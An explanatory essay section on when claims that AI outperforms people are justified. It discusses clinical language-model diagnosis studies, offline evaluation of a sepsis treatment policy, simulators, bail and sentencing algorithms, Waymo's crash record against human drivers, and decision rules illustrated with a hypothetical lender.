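A language model wrote the benchmark-style summaries from records that doctors completed after they knew the diagnosis. Deleting diagnosis terms barely changed the gaps, because symptoms and abbreviations also pointed to the diagnosis. The gaps appeared again in a group of 1,091 other patients.

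These gaps are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival information did not include the patient's own account of the illness, which a doctor could have obtained at the bedside. In another test, six agents that could order examinations scored 7.2 points higher with the summaries and 12.5 points higher with the discharge histories, but their ranking barely changed. Such benchmarks may therefore be adequate for comparing AIs, while exaggerating how well an AI would do in a doctor's place.

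One remedy is to cut off the record before the doctor suspects the diagnosis. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) dates the doctor's suspicion from the first mention of the disease or the first order for a test specific to it, such as an antibody test for cat-scratch disease. Researchers can then check whether an AI would have named the disease earlier. This method will overstate the AI's lead if doctors suspected the disease before they recorded it, and earlier, less specific tests may already hint at which diseases they were considering.

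### How have language models compared with doctors on real records?

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared a model with two experienced physicians on 76 emergency patients. The model had only the health records and limited information available to doctors at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Physicians who did not know the source of each diagnosis judged the answers. The medical reference service epocrates reports that at initial triage the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians, a lead of nine patients over the better one.

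This is stronger evidence than a similar comparison of treatments would be, because a patient's illness does not depend on who diagnoses it. The model's lead was also greatest at triage, when the record contained the fewest conclusions it could reuse. But the two physicians were giving second opinions, so the study does not show how the model compares with a doctor who has examined the patient. It also measured diagnoses, not what happened to patients afterwards. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Brodeur warns that a model might get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

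A study at a virtual urgent care clinic covered treatment as well as diagnosis. The AI questioned patients through a structured chat, then made recommendations that physicians could look at before deciding. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) reports that, across 461 visits, reviewers graded the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians' decisions. The sample included only visits where the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation, so the result does not extend to cases where it was less confident. The grades measured the quality of the advice, not patients' recovery. Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?* notes that K Health, the company that operated the clinic with Cedars-Sinai, funded the work.

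An AI can also match experts' advice without responding properly to the facts of a patient's case. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, changed facts in 224 cancer cases, such as a tumour marker or a failed treatment, and checked whether six models changed their recommendations accordingly. The model that agreed most with the experts came fourth on this test, and the one that agreed least came first. With only six models, the difference in ranking could easily be due to chance.

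None of the six models scored above 17.2% when the change concerned past surgery. Medical reviewers found 29 of 49 such cases incoherent, for example because another part of the record still implied the original fact, but the models also did badly on the coherent ones. A hospital could similarly test for borrowed judgment by deleting the doctors' opinions from a record and checking whether the AI's advice changes.

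### Actions that nobody took

The loan officer could only approve or refuse a loan, but an agent might offer a smaller one, ask for a guarantor or suggest weekly repayments. If nobody at the lender had tried these options, the log contains no outcomes for them, so the overlap that weighting requires is missing. An agent that writes free text can also word the same recommendation in many ways, which makes it hard to calculate how likely the agent was to recommend what the doctor did.

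*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, from November 2026, avoids this by restricting the language model to 25 actions. The model receives a patient's measurements and outputs two digits from 0 to 4, one for the vasopressor dose and one for the fluid dose. Its probabilities for the digits give the exact probability of every action.

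The researchers first trained the model to imitate doctors. At each step, the system draws eight suggestions from it, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the highest estimated long-term value, preferring actions on which its own two estimates roughly agree. If F(a) is the total probability of action a and all actions ranked below it, and F⁻(a) is the same total without a, the system chooses a with probability

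F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸

Suppose the language model gives the best-ranked action a probability of 10%. The system will choose that action if it appears in at least one of the eight draws, which happens 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of the time. An action with zero probability under the language model will still never be chosen.

On 500 patients not used in training, the doctors scored 0.667 and the system scored 0.881 under doubly robust estimation, a gain of 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, so if we ignore the discount on later rewards, these scores correspond to death rates of about 17% for the doctors and 6% for the system.

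A gain this large needs strong evidence, but the effective sample size was only 1.9 patients out of 500. The researchers also had to cap 47% of the per-step weights. Fitted Q-evaluation also scored the system higher, but the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted values, so this is not independent confirmation. Without the preference for actions on which the two estimates agree, the estimated score was 1.022, which is higher than the score would be if every patient had survived. At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the gain was 0.058 and its confidence interval (−0.043 to 0.172) included zero.

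Restricting the options makes it possible to score a language-model policy, but the score can still be unreliable. Each patient needed about ten decisions, and small differences from the doctors' choices multiplied across them. Even a simple numerical model trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46.

The restriction also removes much of the reason for using a language model. The model here received 20 measurements and no notes, and a small numerical network used in its place scored almost the same (0.880). The paper also cites MORE-CLEAR, which does use notes, but its language model only converts them into inputs for a numerical policy.

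### Asking different questions

A medical record contains the answers to the questions that doctors asked and the results of the tests they ordered. An agent in charge of the case might have asked something else. Testing it on the record can underrate it if the record lacks what it would have learned, or overrate it if the record includes answers it would not have sought.

At the lender with identical files, an agent that interviewed applicants might identify all the steady ones, or it might be misled by smooth talk, as the second officer was. The old files are the same in either case, so the lender cannot tell from them which kind of agent it would get.

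Tests that make models gather information have exposed weaknesses that a complete case description would hide. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) revealed the evidence in 1,050 cases one turn at a time and let models decide when to diagnose. The models often misjudged whether they had enough evidence, and some waited too long even when they favoured the correct diagnosis. In *clinicare bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases. Every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed. For some systems, up to a fifth of the correct answers relied on a kind of investigation that the case authors had prohibited.

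Letting models look things up can also help. When Turk had the six models retrieve sections of the chart themselves, five responded better to changes in surgical history. The sixth retrieved the same sections but did no better than before.

A live agent would also have to understand patients without a doctor's help. Doctors translate what patients report into clinical language when they write medical notes, and *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) finds that language models are less accurate when patients describe the illness themselves. An agent that does well on doctors' notes may therefore do worse in its own consultations.

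### When people chose which model to use

Many organisations already use several language models and log how people rate the results. The choice of model can depend on hidden information, as a loan decision can. Suppose half of 1,000 users are lenient readers and half are strict. Lenient readers approve 80% of summaries from model A and 90% from model B, while strict readers approve 40% and 50%. Lenient readers choose A 80% of the time, and strict readers 20%.

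| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the log | 72% | 58% |
| Approval rate if everyone used the model | 60% | 70% |

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomized experiment and a replay of the models are together enough to correct this. In the experiment, chance decides which model each user gets, and the ratings show how users on average judge a given output. Rerunning each model on stored prompts shows what outputs it would produce. The value of model a for prompt x is

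q(x, a) = E[r\*(x, M)]

where M is an output from rerunning the model, and r\*(x, M) is the average rating such an output received in the experiment. The original log is not needed for a valid comparison. It can make the estimate more precise, but in tests on summarization and coding none of the six ways of using the data was best throughout.

The method works because an organisation can rerun a model, unlike a loan officer's interview. It assumes that, given the prompt, a user's hidden characteristics don't affect the output. That is reasonable for a single summary, but in a longer conversation an impatient user sends different follow-up messages, which change what the model writes next. The proof therefore doesn't cover agents that question patients or customers over several turns.

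### Simulated patients and customers

Researchers can use simulators to supply the answers, test results and outcomes that records lack. Zhu and colleagues tested several that generate laboratory results, including general language models given instructions and models trained on hospital records. They measured how much of the diagnostic information in real results the simulated results kept. The instructed models kept 16% to 32% by one measure and 43% to 62% by another, while a publicly available trained simulator kept 72% and 76%. Giving the simulators the final diagnosis made little difference.

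A simulated patient can still be easier to diagnose than a real one. One instructed model, given the diagnosis and the full history, replaced 61% of unexpectedly normal results with abnormal ones typical of the disease. In an exploratory analysis of 175 cases where laboratory results mattered, an agent's top five diagnoses included the right one 8 percentage points more often with simulated results than with real ones. Zhu and colleagues also cite an earlier study, PULSE-CARE, in which agents' scores changed substantially when researchers replaced one simulated patient with another. Repeating a test with several simulators is therefore an easy first check, though the simulators could all share the same fault.

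Simulating treatment is harder. Pickard and colleagues built a sepsis simulator that generates a patient's future one event at a time, much as a language model generates words. To test a drug, they insert it into the record and let the simulator continue. Hidden information in the original records can distort the events it then generates. The researchers use simulation both to choose treatments and to evaluate them, so an error that makes a treatment look attractive can also raise its score.

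People can provide a more independent check. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played patients to test an agent trained on simulated patients. The agent received a higher rating than the untrained version in 46 of 60 matched pairs of interviews. This shows that the training carried over to conversations with people, but the study had no real patients, so it could not measure whether anyone's health improved.

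The lender might similarly use a language model to simulate the refused applicants. A simulator that had learned only from past borrowers, whom the officer had approved, would probably predict too many repayments. A useful test therefore needs outcomes that the officer's choices did not filter. For example, the lender could give loans to a random sample of refused applicants and compare their repayments with the simulator's predictions. For medical treatments, the test could be whether the simulator reproduces the result of a completed randomized trial whose results it was not given.

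Passing such a test supports the simulator only for similar people and actions. The lender would also learn directly from the random loans how refused applicants repay on the usual terms. The simulator would be most useful for terms that nobody had tried, such as weekly repayments, but the lender would need another small experiment to know whether to trust its predictions for those terms.

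## When is the claim that an AI is safer than people justified?

The lender with varied files could prove that its AI would earn at least 10 more than the officer, whatever the officer knew. Someone could then cite that correct calculation to support the much broader claim that AI makes better lending decisions than people. People broaden claims about safety in the same way.

### Winning on part of the job

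People making a decision usually have several things to protect, and an AI may have been scored on only one. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) calls this omitted payoff bias. Its main example is sentencing, where courts in 28 US states use algorithms, typically to predict reoffending. Judges must also weigh culpability, remorse and what punishment the crime deserves, so an algorithm could forecast reoffending better than every judge in the state and still lead to worse sentences. The same forecast is more useful at a bail hearing because, by law, that decision depends mostly on what the person will do if released.

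Even in bail decisions, it matters which outcome the model is trained to predict. The New York model learned to predict missed court dates, and its simulated decisions also cut re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Kleinberg and colleagues report that a model trained to predict violent crime would have cut those re-arrests by 57.3% without jailing more people. A court that cared mainly about violent crime would miss most of that reduction if it used the first model.

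### Which people, and which model?

A log records what people did under the pay, training and tools of the time. The British lender's algorithm beat examiners whose bonuses rewarded the wrong thing. That result doesn't show that it would beat the same examiners with better-designed bonuses.

The people an AI would replace may also be using an AI already. Guerdan and colleagues compare an AI separately with people working alone and with people who have a model's advice, and the two comparisons can give different answers. In the sepsis experiment with written cases, for example, the AI did worse on hard cases than physicians who could see its advice, though it had outscored doctors on hospital records.

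Ludwig and Mullainathan explain such results by saying that an algorithm learns from a "longer" dataset, with far more cases, while a person often has a "wider" one, with more facts about each case. They therefore reject the common goal of getting people to follow the algorithm as often as possible. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly caution that their figures show the size of the possible gains and are not a proposal to let algorithms decide.

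Developers also choose which model to report. The AI Clinician's developers picked it from 500 models. If 500 models were all exactly as good as the doctors and their estimates varied independently, the highest estimate would still be about three standard errors above the truth, which looks like a highly significant gain. Models trained on the same patients resemble one another, so the real exaggeration would be smaller.

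The remedy is to score the winning policy on new cases, as the AI Clinician's developers did with patients from other hospitals. This guards against policies that won by luck, but not against hidden information, which can distort the new records too. A result that stands out in one group of patients needs the same check. The 17,550 sepsis evaluations by Luo and colleagues included one group in which a learned policy scored far better than the doctors, but with so many combinations of policies, patients and rewards, some would look good by chance.

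### Who loses, and what changes later

An AI can improve the average outcome while making some people worse off. Suppose each repaid loan earns a lender 1 unit. An AI earns the lender 100 units more than its loan officer does on city applicants, but refuses 40 rural applicants whom the officer would have approved and who would have repaid. The lender is still 60 units better off, but those 40 applicants go without loans.

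A court that applies one risk-score cut-off to everybody can hold one group to a stricter standard if the same score corresponds to different crime rates in different groups. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that Black and White defendants with the same score on the Public Safety Assessment had different crime rates in places such as Kentucky. The difference favoured White defendants at some scores and Black defendants at others. The crime rates cover only released defendants, so selective labels could account for part of the difference.

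Conditions can also change after an organisation adopts an AI. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research in which courts began using a risk tool but returned to their old pattern of decisions within a few years. A forecast that assumed judges would keep following the tool would have been wrong even if the estimates of risk were perfect.

Removing people from the decision altogether may change who applies. Suppose the original lender replaces its officer with the approve-everyone AI, and another 500 risky applicants who had stayed away because of the interview now apply. Half of them default, and the lender loses 500 on top of the 200 it was already losing. The old log doesn't include these applicants because they had never applied.

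### Driving, where the human record is the hard part

A company can see directly whether its driverless cars crash. To show that they are safer than people, it also has to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same trips.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77, or 841 fewer crashes in total. Waymo builds the benchmark from police records and official estimates of miles driven. It leaves out freeways, adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

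Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The allowance is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary from place to place. The company also can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison would understate the reduction if Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do.

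An independent study, *Rise of the machines: crash experiences of highly automated vehicles and human drivers* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), accounted for unreported crashes by lowering the machines' crash figure instead of raising the human one. The researchers, who worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read companies' accounts of 736 driverless and supervised crashes and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Because this takes judgment, at least two of the three had to agree on each crash.

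Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is based on only 14 crashes. In another seven, nobody recorded whether there was an injury. If all seven involved injuries, the reduction is still about 72%.

The two sources differ most on San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The IIHS figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, and it is not adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% below even the lower benchmark. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because it counts every injury alleged after a Waymo crash, but only police-recorded injuries for human drivers, over a much wider area.

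Critics also point out that robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes involved an empty car. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that airbags can deploy in an empty car too. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, the same reduction as for injuries.

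An AI can appear to harm one group because there is too little data. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes. Waymo's longer record has nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from human drivers.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the US average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 1.6 deaths over the 127 million miles that Waymo had driven by September 2025, so a count of zero or three could easily be luck. An article in The Argument describes a mistake that doubles the apparent danger. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200,000 miles, but each car was in a fatal crash after 100,000. The article accuses a Bloomberg writer of counting deaths per mile for people and each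 car's miles per fatal crash for Waymo. Its author discloses being married to a Google employee.

Waymo's safety record looks less favourable when compared with a different group of human drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* (2026) summarises a report that compared Waymo with New York's professional drivers, including those who work for Uber and Lyft. Waymo's nationwide rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs. These drivers are a sensible comparison group because robotaxis would replace them in New York. But the report compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York, and its result is based on very few severe crashes.

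Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that one crash accounts for a third of the statistical case. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit the queue and pushed another car into the Waymo. Open Plans itself says that the data can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than New York's for-hire drivers.

The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the areas where they operate. It doesn't yet show that they are safer than professional drivers. It also doesn't cover other companies' cars, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues add that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it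 does not make a car "safe". They also warn that robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit by adding traffic. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to decide whether the cars are safe enough, and it uses a separate review for that.

### Must the AI win even in the worst case?

People who accept the same figures can still disagree about what to do with them. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) describes two positions. A neurosurgeon argues that researchers end a drug trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, and that driverless cars have reached that point in a country where more than 39,000 people died in crashes in a year. Others, who wrote a book on automated driving, reply that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. Their analogy is incomplete, because trial monitors check whether more patients die with the drug than without it.

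For decisions based on old records, the cautious position is a worst-case rule, under which an AI should replace people only if it does better than they do in the worst case compatible with the data. The alternative is an expected-benefit rule, which weighs each possible result by its likelihood.

The worst-case rule works well for the original lender. Approving everyone could change profit by anything from −1,500 to +500, so the lender keeps its officer and avoids a loss of 340. The rule can also favour replacing an officer with an AI. The officer who falls for smooth talk loses 340, and an AI that refuses everyone is certain to avoid that loss.

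But the lender whose officer tosses a coin has the same log as the original lender, so the worst-case rule keeps that officer too, which costs the lender 140 for every 1,000 applicants. Supporters of expected benefit object to this because the rule counts the harm an AI might do but ignores the harm people are already doing, which in medicine or driving includes deaths.

To use the expected-benefit rule, the lender needs the probability, p, that its officer reads people well and isn't just guessing. If those are the only two possibilities, the expected change in profit is

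(−340 × p) + 140 × (1 − p) = 140 − 480p

The lender should replace the officer if p is below about 29%, but it can't get p from the log. If it took p from the bail study in which about 10% of judges improved on the algorithm, the expected gain would be 92. If it relied on the Chinese study in which loan officers' impressions added profit, it might set p well above 29% and keep the officer. People who stand to profit from the AI will also be tempted to choose a low p.

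A small trial can do better than either rule. Suppose p is 50%. Replacing the officer would lose 100 on average, and keeping the officer would change nothing. The lender could instead lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom the officer refused. It would lose about 68 if the officer reads people well and gain about 28 if the officer is guessing, for an average loss of 20. The results would almost certainly show which is true, since about 58 applicants would repay in the first case and about 82 in the second. If the officer is guessing, the lender can then approve the other 400 refused applicants and gain 112. There is a 50% chance of this, so the trial is worth 56 − 20 = 36 on average.

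The case for caution is strongest when a trial like this is cheap and quick, because waiting for the result does little harm. It is weaker when people will die during the delay and nobody can get the evidence without using the AI. Schneier quotes a 2016 paper, *Driving to safety*, which calculated that proving driverless cars reliable could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. A regulator that demanded such proof before allowing any driverless cars would have prevented the driving that now provides the evidence. Regulators can avoid this problem, without assuming that the cars are safe, by expanding their use gradually and limiting how many people are exposed at each stage.

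The two rules now largely agree about Waymo's injury crashes when Waymo is compared with average drivers in its current cities, because it keeps its advantage even under the harsh comparison for San Francisco. The rules can still disagree about replacing New York's professional drivers, because the record of severe crashes is consistent with either Waymo or those drivers being safer.

### What a sound claim states

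A sound claim is detailed enough for readers to see what it covers and what would overturn it. The table gives that detail for the original lender's approve-everyone AI and for Waymo. The lender's entry uses only what the lender could know from its log.

| | Lender's AI | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 applicants with identical files, on the usual loan terms | 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas, excluding freeways |
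| Outcome | Lender's profit | Injury crashes |
| Human comparator | Officer who interviews everyone and has no AI | All drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas |
| Share of disagreement cases | 50%, all of them people the officer refused | Not needed, because the cars' own crashes are known |
| Hidden information considered | Interview answers | Conditions missing from the mileage data, such as time of day |
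| Conclusion fails if | Λ reaches about 1.39 | The human benchmark is about 5.6 times too high |
| Planned trial or monitoring | Loans to 100 randomly chosen refused applicants | Monthly mileage reports for each location, as the IIHS researchers recommend |

Any claimed gain can be checked quickly against how often the AI and people disagree. Suppose a hospital says that an AI would cut deaths from 20% of patients to 15%, but the AI and the doctors disagree about only 10% of patients. The whole five-point gain has to come from that 10%, so the AI would have to save half of those patients. That would be remarkable, so the hospital should look for an error in its estimate.

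A sound claim also includes an explanation of the value of Λ that staff can judge. The lender could write, "For applicants with this file, approving everyone would earn more than our officer's decisions do, but only if interviews have almost no influence on who gets a loan. We think interviews have more influence than that, so before changing anything, we will lend to 100 of the people we refused."
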